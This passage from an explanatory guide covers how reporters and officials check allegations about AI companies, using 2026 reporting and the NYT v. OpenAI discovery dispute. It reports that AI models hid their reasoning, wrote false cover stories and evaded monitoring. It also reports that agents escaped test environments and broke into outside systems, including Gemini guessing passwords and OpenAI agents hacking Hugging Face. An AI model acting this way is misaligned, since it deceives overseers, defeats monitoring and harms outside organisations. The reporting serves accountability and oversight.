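In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Her sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. She also reported that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story". This matters because developers have models write out their reasoning partly so that people or software can check it for signs of cheating.

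Two dozen sources are good evidence that there is real worry inside the companies, because employees know their own opinions first-hand. They are much weaker evidence of how common that worry is, since the two companies employ thousands of people and the worried ones have more reason to talk to a reporter.

The strength of the claim about hidden reasoning depends on how many sources ran the tests or read the transcripts. Mills attributes the claim to "researchers" and "sources" without saying how many. Retellings obscured this omission. For example, IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* cites more than two dozen sources for the hidden reasoning itself.

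Suppose one such account is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Twenty-four independent accounts would multiply the odds by 3²⁴, or about 280 billion. If the accounts go back to three researchers who saw different tests, the multiplier is 27. If everyone heard the claim from one colleague, the multiplier is 3, and the other 23 sources only confirm that the colleague said it. Readers cannot tell which case is closest to the truth, because the story doesn't explain how each source knew.

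A researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". This is the most striking quotation in the story, but it doesn't help with verification because it is a prediction about future models, not an account of something a model has done.

Other parts of the story have better support, including public evidence that the companies have powerful unreleased models. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis using a research version of Claude, and an OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. Unreleased models were also involved in the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as OpenAI has acknowledged.

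Some insiders have also expressed similar fears under their own names. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported in September that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, writing that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Their statements corroborate that insiders have these fears, but not the claim that a particular internal model hid its reasoning.

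The closest public support for that claim concerns a different model. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just released, was better at avoiding monitoring. This makes it more plausible that stronger internal models also avoid monitoring. But Mills names no internal model that hid its reasoning and gives no date or test.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Neither published reply mentions hidden reasoning, but readers don't know exactly what Axios asked or how much of each reply it printed, so they can't treat the omission as an admission.

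The allegation is also partly flattering. A company accused of building models too powerful to release has less reason to angrily deny it than one accused of stealing a rival's weights. In its story about Mythos, AFP reported that critics had already accused Anthropic of exaggerating that model's powers. So the lack of a denial is weaker evidence here than it would be for most accusations.

### Google confirms three break-ins

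On 18 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, during a test run by the evaluation firm Irregular. Google confirmed it the same day. Sabin (2026) explains in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini's task was to get information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Irregular had not meant the model to have internet access. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two.

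According to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, Irregular alerted Google to the break-ins in late July, but Google said nothing publicly until the Journal asked, roughly seven weeks later. Google argued that it did not have to disclose the incidents because the model had done no damage and had stopped when it detected the mistake. Anthropic, by contrast, had announced similar incidents itself after reviewing 141,006 test sessions and finding that Claude had entered three organisations' systems, CTV News reported.

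So Google's silence over the summer was poor evidence that nothing had happened. Reporters also had a good reason to ask, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents linked to the testing firm Irregular. When several of a firm's customers have the same problem, it makes sense to ask the others about it.

Google and Irregular both confirmed the break-ins, an embarrassing admission for each company, and that settled whether they took place. Google's claim that the model "acted appropriately" still needs checking. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) quotes a Google executive as saying that Gemini stopped each time it realised it had reached a real company. A reporter would need the transcripts to check that, since they should show what Gemini did after the first sign that the target was real.

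Google declined to name the three companies or the version of Gemini, so a reporter could not ask the companies what they had seen in their own logs or tell whether the public was using the same model.

### Checking the engineer's story

Suppose the engineer in the invented case takes her allegation to a reporter. A contract or payslip can show that she works for the company, but the reporter also needs to know which systems she can use. The reporter can ask, for each of the four claims in the allegation, whether the engineer saw it herself, heard about it or worked it out. For example, the engineer may have seen the unlabelled job but only heard that the chief executive ordered it.

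If the engineer supplies documents, the reporter can examine their metadata, which records each file's author, dates and software. A memo dated March in a file created in June needs an explanation, though the engineer may just have exported it in June. Metadata that fits the story proves little, because anyone can edit it.

Reporters can often check whether someone has changed the signed text of an email, because many companies' mail servers add a digital signature to outgoing messages. The check requires the complete email file, not a screenshot or forwarded copy. Internal messages may have no such signature, and a valid one shows only that the company's server signed the message, not that its contents are true.

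The technician at the hosting firm would be a good second source. To keep his account independent, the reporter could ask how he prepared the weekly report and whether anything about it changed, without mentioning a secret training run.

Sources can also make predictions that the reporter checks later. In March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos, Axios' *AI's looming cyber nightmare* (2026) gave the model's name and reported that Anthropic was privately warning officials about its use in cyberattacks. The announcement in April confirmed the name and the company's concern. This was good evidence that the sources had real access, but it didn't show that their forecast of more large-scale attacks in 2026 was right.

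The engineer might predict that the company will withdraw a particular model version next month, or that a named data file will disappear from the next inventory. The reporter should record the prediction with a date and decide in advance what would count as the prediction failing. A prediction like "They will try to cover this up" is too vague, because almost anything the company did could seem to fit.

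### Asking the company and reading its answer

The reporter should put each part of the allegation to the company separately. The company could answer "Did you secretly train the model to praise your chief executive?" with a general statement about its values. It would be better to ask whether any job used those chips during the nine days, who approved it, what data it used, and when the board learned of it. She should also ask who checked the answers and which records they read. A press officer who honestly repeats what the chief executive told him does not corroborate it, just as the mayor of Memphis did not corroborate xAI's turbine count by repeating it.

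A company's confirmation is strongest when it covers specific facts the company would rather not admit. The reporter should separate those facts from the company's explanation of them, such as Google's account of why Gemini stopped.

A narrowly worded denial can be true without ruling out the allegation. "There was no unauthorised training run" could be true if the chief executive authorised it, and "The board knew about every major run" could be true if the company didn't consider this one major. Anthropic's statement that it had seen no activity beyond the vendor didn't cover what had happened inside the vendor's systems. The reporter can then ask about whatever the denial left out. If the company answers every other question but avoids that one, its silence is more suspicious, although a continuing investigation or a security concern could also explain it.

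A company's refusal to comment is usually weak evidence. If companies refuse to comment on 80% of true allegations about unreleased models and 70% of false ones, a refusal raises the probability that an allegation is true from 50% to only 53%. A specific denial is stronger evidence, particularly from a company with outside investors, because a false one could bring legal trouble. But how much it shows depends on whether the person who issued it knew the facts.

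### Forged documents and exposed sources

AI tools have made it easy to fake a convincing memo or a screenshot of a staff chat. The forger might be a hoaxer or a rival, or somebody might slip one false page into a genuine set, so the reporter has to authenticate each document separately. If she publishes one forgery, the company can disprove it and use it to discredit the rest of the story, even if the insider is right. When she can't authenticate a document, she can still use it as a lead and look for the same facts elsewhere.

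Checking a claim can also expose the source. In the Mythos case, each request in the live demonstration could have left a log entry. If the reporter had chosen an unusual task and then described it in print, Anthropic could have searched the logs for that task and perhaps found the account. Bloomberg withheld the contractor's name for security reasons, but Anthropic uses only a few such vendors, so even a general description of the source's work narrowed the search.

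A leaked document carries a similar risk. The company may know who opened the file, or may have given staff slightly different copies to identify whoever leaked one. The Pangu account's author published no internal documents for fear of being traced. The reporter can paraphrase instead of quoting, and should agree with the engineer on which details she can mention before contacting the company.

The details that would best confirm the story are often known to very few people. If only four employees know the name of the data file, a reporter who asks about it reveals to the company that one of those four has probably talked. It would be safer to ask first about the nine days of chip use, which staff at the hosting firm could also have noticed.

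## The New York Times v. OpenAI: court-ordered inspection of training data and chat logs

A party to a lawsuit can often demand data files that a reporter could only ask about. The New York Times sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles to build AI products such as ChatGPT. In April 2025 the federal courts combined a dozen similar cases before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang supervises discovery, the stage before trial in which each side can demand the other's documents, data and sworn testimony.

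The news organisations wanted to find out how much of their work OpenAI had used in training and how often ChatGPT repeated it to users. OpenAI held the evidence on both. Much of what the public knows about the publishers' attempts to get this evidence comes from their joint motion of July 2026 (News Plaintiffs, 2026), in which they ask the court to punish OpenAI for obstructing them. The motion is one side's account, which OpenAI disputes, and many of its passages are blacked out.

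### A controlled room in San Francisco

In February 2024 the Times asked for records of how OpenAI had used its articles in training. OpenAI agreed to let the plaintiffs inspect training data on terms to be negotiated. At a hearing that September, its lawyer said the company had no tools to search the data efficiently. OpenAI instead proposed a "sandbox", a tightly controlled computing environment that the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts could use in one room in San Francisco, on OpenAI's laptops. Wang ordered the company to set it up.

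The *Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025), which sets out Microsoft's terms in the same case, gives an idea of how such a room works. Inspectors use a secured laptop with no connection to unauthorised computers, and the data is for "attorneys' eyes only". That label depends on a protective order, in which a judge limits who may see the material one side hands over and what they may do with it. The label normally lets outside lawyers and approved experts see the material but not the client's own staff, so a newspaper's lawyers may study evidence that its reporters cannot read.

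The plaintiffs' experts ran the searches themselves, so they did not have to trust OpenAI's results, but they depended on its machines. They complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They also said OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches that were still running.

On 14 November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the plaintiffs' search data on one of two virtual machines. TechCrunch's report, *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit*, says the publishers' team had spent over 150 hours searching since 1 November. That total includes work that was not lost. Karpan (2024), in *NYT To OpenAI*, describes the lost part as a week's worth of results. OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the folder structure, which mattered because the search was meant to show where in the training data an article appeared.

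Both sides wrote to the court about the erasure. The publishers' lawyers first described it as accidental, but in 2026 they listed it among the ways OpenAI had made the inspection difficult. The training data was still there, so the plaintiffs could repeat the searches and mainly lost time. They then spent three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself.

### The order to keep chats

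The publishers also wanted ChatGPT's logs, which OpenAI was routinely deleting. In January 2025 Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the relevant chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI*. On 13 May she ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", including conversations that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' decisions and called it "a dragnet for evidence there is no reason to believe exists".

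The *Proposed Order re Conversation Data Sampling* (2025) records Wang's hypothetical example of someone who uses ChatGPT to get round a newspaper's paywall and then deletes the conversation to avoid liability. If people did this often, the surviving chats would make the behaviour look rarer than it was, so Wang had a reason to care about the deleted chats in particular.

Stein upheld the order in June, as MediaPost's *Lawsuit Fatigue* (2025) reports. The two sides agreed to end the continuing duty that October, with some exceptions. The publishers say OpenAI kept deleting logs, including some meant for the sample described below. OpenAI denies violating the order. Wang had not settled the dispute in February 2026, when she told the parties there was "an ongoing issue about how and whether" OpenAI had complied.

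### The fight over 20 million conversations

The plaintiffs had asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI proposed 20 million, which software would first de-identify by removing names and other personal details. By October 2025 it was refusing to hand over the whole sample. It offered instead to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant conversations. OpenAI (2025) suggested finding them by n-gram matching, which looks for identical runs of words.

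OpenAI's strongest argument was about the privacy of users who weren't part of the lawsuit. Its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) says the plaintiffs concede that more than 99.99% of the conversations have nothing to do with their claims about ChatGPT's answers. The publishers replied in a letter to Wang that privacy was a "pretext" (News Plaintiffs, 2025). Wang accepted that OpenAI's concern was sincere, but thought de-identification and the protective order addressed it, and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations.

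Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026. He reasoned that users had a weaker privacy interest than people recorded by a wiretap, because they had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which keeps them in the normal course of business. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome method. Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* reports that, according to OpenAI, the plaintiffs can search the conversations but cannot copy or print anything that isn't directly relevant.

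The court addressed both privacy and trade secrets by restricting who could see the material and what they could do with it, while still allowing the inspection. I would be wary of OpenAI's alternative in any investigation, because the accused would decide what counted as relevant.

Searching for identical words would also miss articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased, and a file of only the relevant chats could not show how common such chats were.

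The de-identified sample that OpenAI delivered on 15 December 2025 contained more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called it "unusable". A version with fewer redactions followed on 22 January 2026, a week before the end of fact discovery.

### What a sample of that size can establish

The earlier calculation for rare triggers also applies to chat logs. If ChatGPT does something once in a million conversations, a random sample of 20 million should contain about 20 examples, and the chance of finding none is about two in a billion. If only 0.01% of the sample were relevant, which is OpenAI's own figure, that would still be 2,000 conversations, enough to estimate the rate to within about 4% of its value.

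Even if the sample contained no examples, the true rate could still be as high as three in 20 million, by the rule of thumb used earlier. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). If the total were 20 billion, up to 3,000 examples could remain outside the sample.

Random sampling is a poor way to find misuse that happened only a few times. If an executive's hidden instruction affected five conversations out of 20 billion, the sample would have a 0.5% chance of including any of them. An investigator would do much better to ask for every log from the accounts and dates that the insider named.

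These figures also assume that the sample is random. The publishers say OpenAI replaced up to a tenth of the chosen conversations, partly because it had deleted the originals and partly because of a processing error. They say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up articles online. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is normally relevant, but the rate was one in 1,000 among the 2 million that were replaced. The intended sample would have held 3,800 relevant conversations, and the altered one would hold 2,000. Taking a bigger sample in the same way would not correct this.

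### What OpenAI could already search

The publishers' most serious accusation is that much of this argument was unnecessary. It concerns Project Giraffe, an internal effort that OpenAI says was meant to limit copying by its models. According to a press report reproduced by Currier, Wang found OpenAI's witness on the subject, Vincent Monaco, badly prepared for his first deposition (questioning under oath before trial) and ordered another. The publishers say that in April 2026 Monaco admitted OpenAI could search chat logs and had held a de-identified set of 78 million conversations since June 2023.

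Yet in May 2025 Monaco had sworn that OpenAI had no way to search a large set of logs for specific content. The two statements may be easier to reconcile than the publishers suggest, because a tool that works on one prepared dataset may not work on tens of billions of compressed logs. The public can't judge this properly because much of his testimony is redacted in the motion. But the prepared dataset was plainly worth mentioning while the two sides were negotiating over a sample.

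Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against copying. Two months later OpenAI said the set of 78 million had been available on the inspection machine since April 2025. If so, the plaintiffs had spent months demanding data they could already access, because nobody had told them which files it was in.

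Under the federal rules, a judge can make a party that disobeys discovery orders pay its opponent's costs, bar it from using certain evidence, or treat disputed facts as proved. If a party destroyed electronic records to keep them from its opponent, the judge can also tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to that party. The publishers want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to find that the logs contain substantial copying.

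OpenAI denies misrepresenting its ability to search, according to *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026). MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls the sanctions motion an "end run around proving their case" and says it has spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on discovery. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early November 2026. Stein also had not yet decided whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, a question both sides had asked him to decide without a trial.

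### Using these methods on an allegation of misuse

In the engineer's case, the director should secure the records before arguing about who may read them, because routine housekeeping can destroy evidence. The publishers say OpenAI keeps chats in searchable form for about 30 days before deleting or compressing them. The director could order the company in writing to suspend deletion of the job logs from the nine days, the training files, the saved versions of the model and the relevant staff messages. She should also ask the hosting firm to keep its records, and have someone who doesn't report to the chief executive make the copies.

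The inspection should happen on machines that the company does not control. An outside firm could hold a copy of the records, back up the investigators' work every night, and log everything an administrator does. An erasure would then set the investigators back a few hours, and the log would help show whether it was accidental. When the data is too sensitive to copy, a developer may be able to answer private queries on a hidden dataset.

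Before negotiating new searches, the investigators should ask what the company has already searched, with which tools, and what datasets it has prepared. These questions are more useful than "Can you search your logs?", which the company can answer for all its logs at once. The investigators and the company can then agree on search terms and test them on a few hundred dummy records planted among the real ones. If the search finds only half of the dummies, finding nothing in the real records is much weaker evidence that there was nothing to find.

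Investigators should look beyond the data to messages and sworn testimony, which gave the publishers their best evidence of what executives thought. Chat logs could not have revealed this. Arab News' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense* reports that OpenAI's head of ChatGPT described its products as "largely substitutive" for publishers' work. The publishers chose the quotations, and Microsoft says those from its own staff do not undermine its defence.

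A board can suspend an executive who withholds records, though it has no judge to impose sanctions. A journalist has no right to discovery, which the Times got by bringing a recognised legal claim over articles it owned. The engineer might have a claim if the company dismissed her for speaking up, and shareholders might have one if it misled them, but each could demand only records relevant to that claim. Agencies and congressional committees can seek records without suing first.

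A lawsuit is also too slow to stop ongoing misuse. The Times waited almost 25 months from its complaint to get a usable set of chats. Even then, a protective order can keep the lawyers' findings from the public. The executives' remarks came out only in September 2026, when previously redacted parts of a court filing became public.

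## Government demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

The New York Times had to sue OpenAI to see its training data. Governments can often demand a company's records without suing, and in 2026 several did. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had hacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Anthropic then disclosed three similar break-ins by Claude. By early November a US senator, California's attorney general, the European Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, had sent questions to one or both companies. The companies had already admitted these incidents, so the officials mainly wanted to know what the companies had left out, such as how many other incidents there had been.

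### Letters from Congress

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September. According to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026), he asked 16 questions, including why OpenAI kept testing after it saw signs of "rogue AI activity". He also asked for a list of every time since the company's founding that its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that he asked for a wide range of documents as well, all by 1 October.

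MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* quotes Hawley's complaint that OpenAI had redacted important details from what it had already released, and that outside investigators could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). This reply does not answer the 16 questions. No fuller reply appears to have become public since the deadline, though OpenAI may have answered privately. Members of the House of Representatives had asked for internal incident logs by 24 August. OpenAI gave them only some, a week late, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing the company over copyright.

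OpenAI could respond this way because a letter from a member of Congress has no legal force. A subpoena legally requires the recipient to produce documents or testify. A Senate subcommittee can issue one if its rules allow, usually with the agreement of the senior member from the other party or after a vote. The subcommittee doesn't need evidence that anyone broke the law, but its questions must be relevant to a subject on which Congress could legislate.

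A company that objects to a congressional subpoena usually has to refuse it and defend the refusal later. The Senate can then vote to refer the company or its executives to prosecutors for contempt of Congress, a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in prison for individuals. It can also ask a federal court to order compliance, and anyone who disobeys that order is in contempt of court. Both routes take time and votes, and prosecutors may decline to bring a case.

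A false answer is riskier for the company than silence. Anyone who knowingly makes an important false statement in a congressional investigation can face up to five years in prison, even if they were not under oath. This law can cover a reply to a letter like Hawley's if he wrote it with his subcommittee's authority. A company with something to hide is therefore safest giving a short, accurate answer that leaves things out.

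### California's subpoena

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI, probably on 29 or 30 September, shortly before the news spread on 1 October. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* quotes a statement he made on Wednesday 30 September, and an undated press release from the California Department of Justice gives the day of service as "yesterday".

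Bonta was already investigating the Hugging Face attack, and the subpoena extended his questions to other cybersecurity incidents and risks. He has not published the questions. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information about the incident and describing the steps it had taken since, but outsiders can't tell how much the company has handed over.

The likely legal basis is a California statute that lets the head of a state department demand documents and testimony on matters within the department's authority. Bonta doesn't need evidence of a violation to issue a subpoena. If a company refuses to comply, he has to ask a state court to enforce the subpoena, and the company can argue that the subpoena is irrelevant or too broad. If the court orders the company to comply and it still refuses, the court can punish it for contempt.

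### The FTC's demands and the Morton Salt case

On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Citing one unnamed person, Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that each demand was more than 50 pages long and that the FTC asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

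The FTC's inquiry into hacking covers marketing because the agency's main consumer protection power is over unfair or deceptive business practices. It therefore needs to compare what the companies told customers about safety with what their staff knew.

To issue such a demand, the FTC needs reason to believe that the recipient may have relevant material. It must also describe the conduct it is investigating and the law that may apply. It doesn't need evidence that the recipient did anything wrong.

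In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court explained why agencies have this freedom. The FTC had ordered a group of salt producers to stop certain pricing practices, and later demanded reports showing how they had complied. The producers objected that the agency was fishing for violations, but the Court sided with the FTC. Justice Robert Jackson compared an agency to a grand jury, which can investigate on suspicion or just to make sure that nobody is breaking the law. He wrote that even a demand prompted by "nothing more than official curiosity" could be lawful if the inquiry was within the agency's authority, the demand was not too indefinite and the information was reasonably relevant.

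Because this threshold is low, an agency with authority over the subject could lawfully demand the job logs on an insider's allegation, even at the odds of 1 to 20 that the director in the invented case began with. The director could hardly dismiss a chief executive on the same evidence.

A company that objects has to discuss its objections with FTC staff and can then petition the FTC to cancel or narrow the demand, normally within 20 days. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that period would have ended on 3 November unless the FTC extended it. The FTC usually publishes these petitions, and none from either company appears to be public. If a company ignores the demand, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it, and the court will apply the test from *Morton Salt*.

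The company's representative must also swear that the company has produced everything the demand covers. Leaving out a damaging file would therefore require someone to swear falsely, which is much riskier than giving a senator an incomplete answer.

Curi reports that the FTC also plans to compel top AI executives to testify. CBS News described this, probably mistakenly, as testimony before Congress, since witnesses who receive FTC demands testify to the agency's own investigators.

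The engineer might do better to take the allegation to the FTC than to the regulators who enforce AI safety laws. If the company advertises its model as impartial while secretly training it to praise the chief executive, it may be deceiving customers, and proving that doesn't require showing a catastrophic risk. State attorneys general are already using consumer law this way. On the same day as the FTC's demands, a group of them sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot. But if the company hid only an internal experiment and made no misleading claim to customers, the FTC would have weaker grounds to intervene.

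### The European requests of August and November

The European Commission acted before any of the American agencies. On 2 August, its AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month.

The best available date for the AI Office's first requests for information is 24 August, which Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in dealings with the AI Office, so he is well placed to know. An article on the legal site Mondaq gives 29 August, but this must be wrong, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already been sent requests. The mistake probably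 comes from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, which *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) dates to the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

Some of the requests concerned security, outside testing, and how developers monitor models after release. Others went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, and that the AI Office had found the documents they provided voluntarily insufficient.

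Headlines that month about an EU investigation of the two companies were probably overstated. The Commission treats a request for information as a step that may lead to a formal investigation, and in November Virkkunen still described an investigation as something the Commission could open.

She told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had answered the first requests and that the AI Office was analysing the answers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. On Friday 6 November, the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. No answers to these questions appear to be public.

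Virkkunen questioned the companies again because, although they had filed incident reports, the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Indian Express article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies had told the Commission about the July incidents before announcing them. But OpenAI had not reported an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) says that the Commission acknowledged this omission and that the Act required a report.

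### From documents to access: Articles 90 to 93

The AI Act gives the Commission a series of powers over developers of general-purpose models. They are set out in four articles:

- **Article 90** lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or is powerful enough to fall under the strictest rules. The panel has to give its reasons and describe the facts.
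- **Article 91** lets the Commission demand the documents that a developer must keep, and any further information it needs to check whether the developer is obeying the Act.
- **Article 92** lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through a developer interface or by other technical means, including source code.
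- **Article 93** lets the Commission require a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission did not need an alert from the panel before sending its August requests. A panel member who heard a credible account from an insider could perhaps use Article 90 to bring it to the AI Office, but only if the panel agreed and the risk was large. An employee can also write to the office directly. WTOP News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

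Article 92 fills a gap that had been obvious a few months earlier, in May, when the Commission could do little except keep talking to Anthropic about access to its model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model that month, but Anthropic had not offered access to Mythos after four or five meetings.

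The EU now has a legal right to demand access, but may still struggle to get it. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* presents these powers as a fallback for when informal discussions with a developer are not sufficient. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the EU waited months to test Mythos because of US export control orders, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again. The AI Office also has only about 125 staff for all its work.

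A developer that gives misleading information, refuses access to a model or disobeys an order to reduce a risk can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Whether it applies to a developer that ignored the August letters is less clear. Mätzler says the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system, such as a finished chatbot, but the Commission can fine it for a false answer. For the models underneath such systems, the same article says that ignoring a request can bring a fine. The recipients Virkkunen spoke of did answer, so this question may never reach a court.

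A company can ask the EU's courts to annul a binding Commission decision and to cancel or reduce a fine. It would probably struggle to challenge a request, because a request does not yet bind it to anything.

The rules for finished systems may be more useful in the engineer's case. According to Mondaq, when a company builds a system on its own model, the AI Office can inspect the company's premises and interview people there. It could then ask her colleagues who ordered the training run, which it could not learn by testing the model.

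### Does the Act reach a model still in testing?

The summer's incidents happened during tests, and the Act largely exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for such work. The New Indian Express reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, say its rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". Soares quotes the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori, who calls the Act "product legislation" and sees no consensus on how it applies to unreleased models.

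The Commission disagrees, but its officials have explained its position differently. It told Soares that developers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. The New Indian Express quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that the Commission can enforce the law even during testing if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that another official told Euronews that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would start to apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market.

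Unlike the last version, the first covers a developer whose model never escapes. This matters to an insider who alleges secret misuse inside a company, because such misuse may involve no escape and no outside victim.

The best argument for the broad reading is that developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. This duty would make little sense if the Act did not apply before release. One way to reconcile it with the exemption is to apply the developer's duties to a model's development once the developer intends to sell the model. But the rules could then fail to cover a model that the developer never meant to release.

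The narrower reading is also open to challenge, because the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out. The Commission might argue that the test became a real-world test once the agents reached Hugging Face. But the Act defines such tests as ones meant to gather data outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI was trying to keep its agents inside one. No court has ruled on the question, and a company can answer the Commission's requests without conceding that the Act applies.

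The Commission could still ask about the model in the engineer's story, because the public already uses it. Asking about an internal-only model would be much harder, because an explanatory passage in the Act says the duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

### A search instead of a request: X in Paris

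French prosecutors have used a more forceful method against Elon Musk's X. In January 2025 they received complaints, including one from the MP Éric Bothorel, that X had distorted what users saw by manipulating its recommendation algorithm. The engineer's allegation is similar, since in both cases an owner may have secretly altered a system that the public trusts.

In July 2025 the prosecutors asked police to investigate possible crimes, including tampering with an automated data system. X called the inquiry politically motivated and refused to hand over its algorithm. The inquiry later grew to include Grok's sexual deepfakes and its answers about the Holocaust. In February 2026 investigators searched X's offices in Paris.

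A search is more revealing than a written demand because the company can't choose which records to produce and has no time to tidy them, but it requires stronger grounds for suspicion. French investigators at this stage normally need either the occupant's consent or a judge's permission. A US search warrant requires probable cause, meaning specific facts that make it reasonable to expect evidence of a crime in the place to be searched. An engineer's uncorroborated account might not be enough.

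The search did not prove that anyone had manipulated the algorithm. A French office may also hold little of the evidence if the engineers and their records are in the United States.

### Laws against false statements

An official who can't prove the original misconduct may still be able to prove that the company lied about it. Several laws now make this easier. Kodama and Chen explain that under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The same limit applies if it fails to report a critical safety incident or breaks its own published safety framework.

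A penalty of $1 million is small for a company with billions in revenue. The threat of embarrassment, or of prosecution for lying to federal officials, probably matters more.

Mandatory reports also give investigators a dated account to compare with later statements. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The report must include the root cause and the chain of events, and the developer must keep the records for at least five years. An official could use a report filed in July to check an executive's later claim that nobody understood the problem until autumn.

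These rules would help the engineer only indirectly, since secret praise for a chief executive is not a catastrophic risk. But SB 53 makes a developer's safety framework binding. If the company promises in its framework to log and review every training run, an unlogged run for any purpose might violate it. Kodama and Chen note that California also protects any employee in the state, not just staff who work on risk, who reports a suspected violation of state or federal law to the government.

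### What the documents can prove

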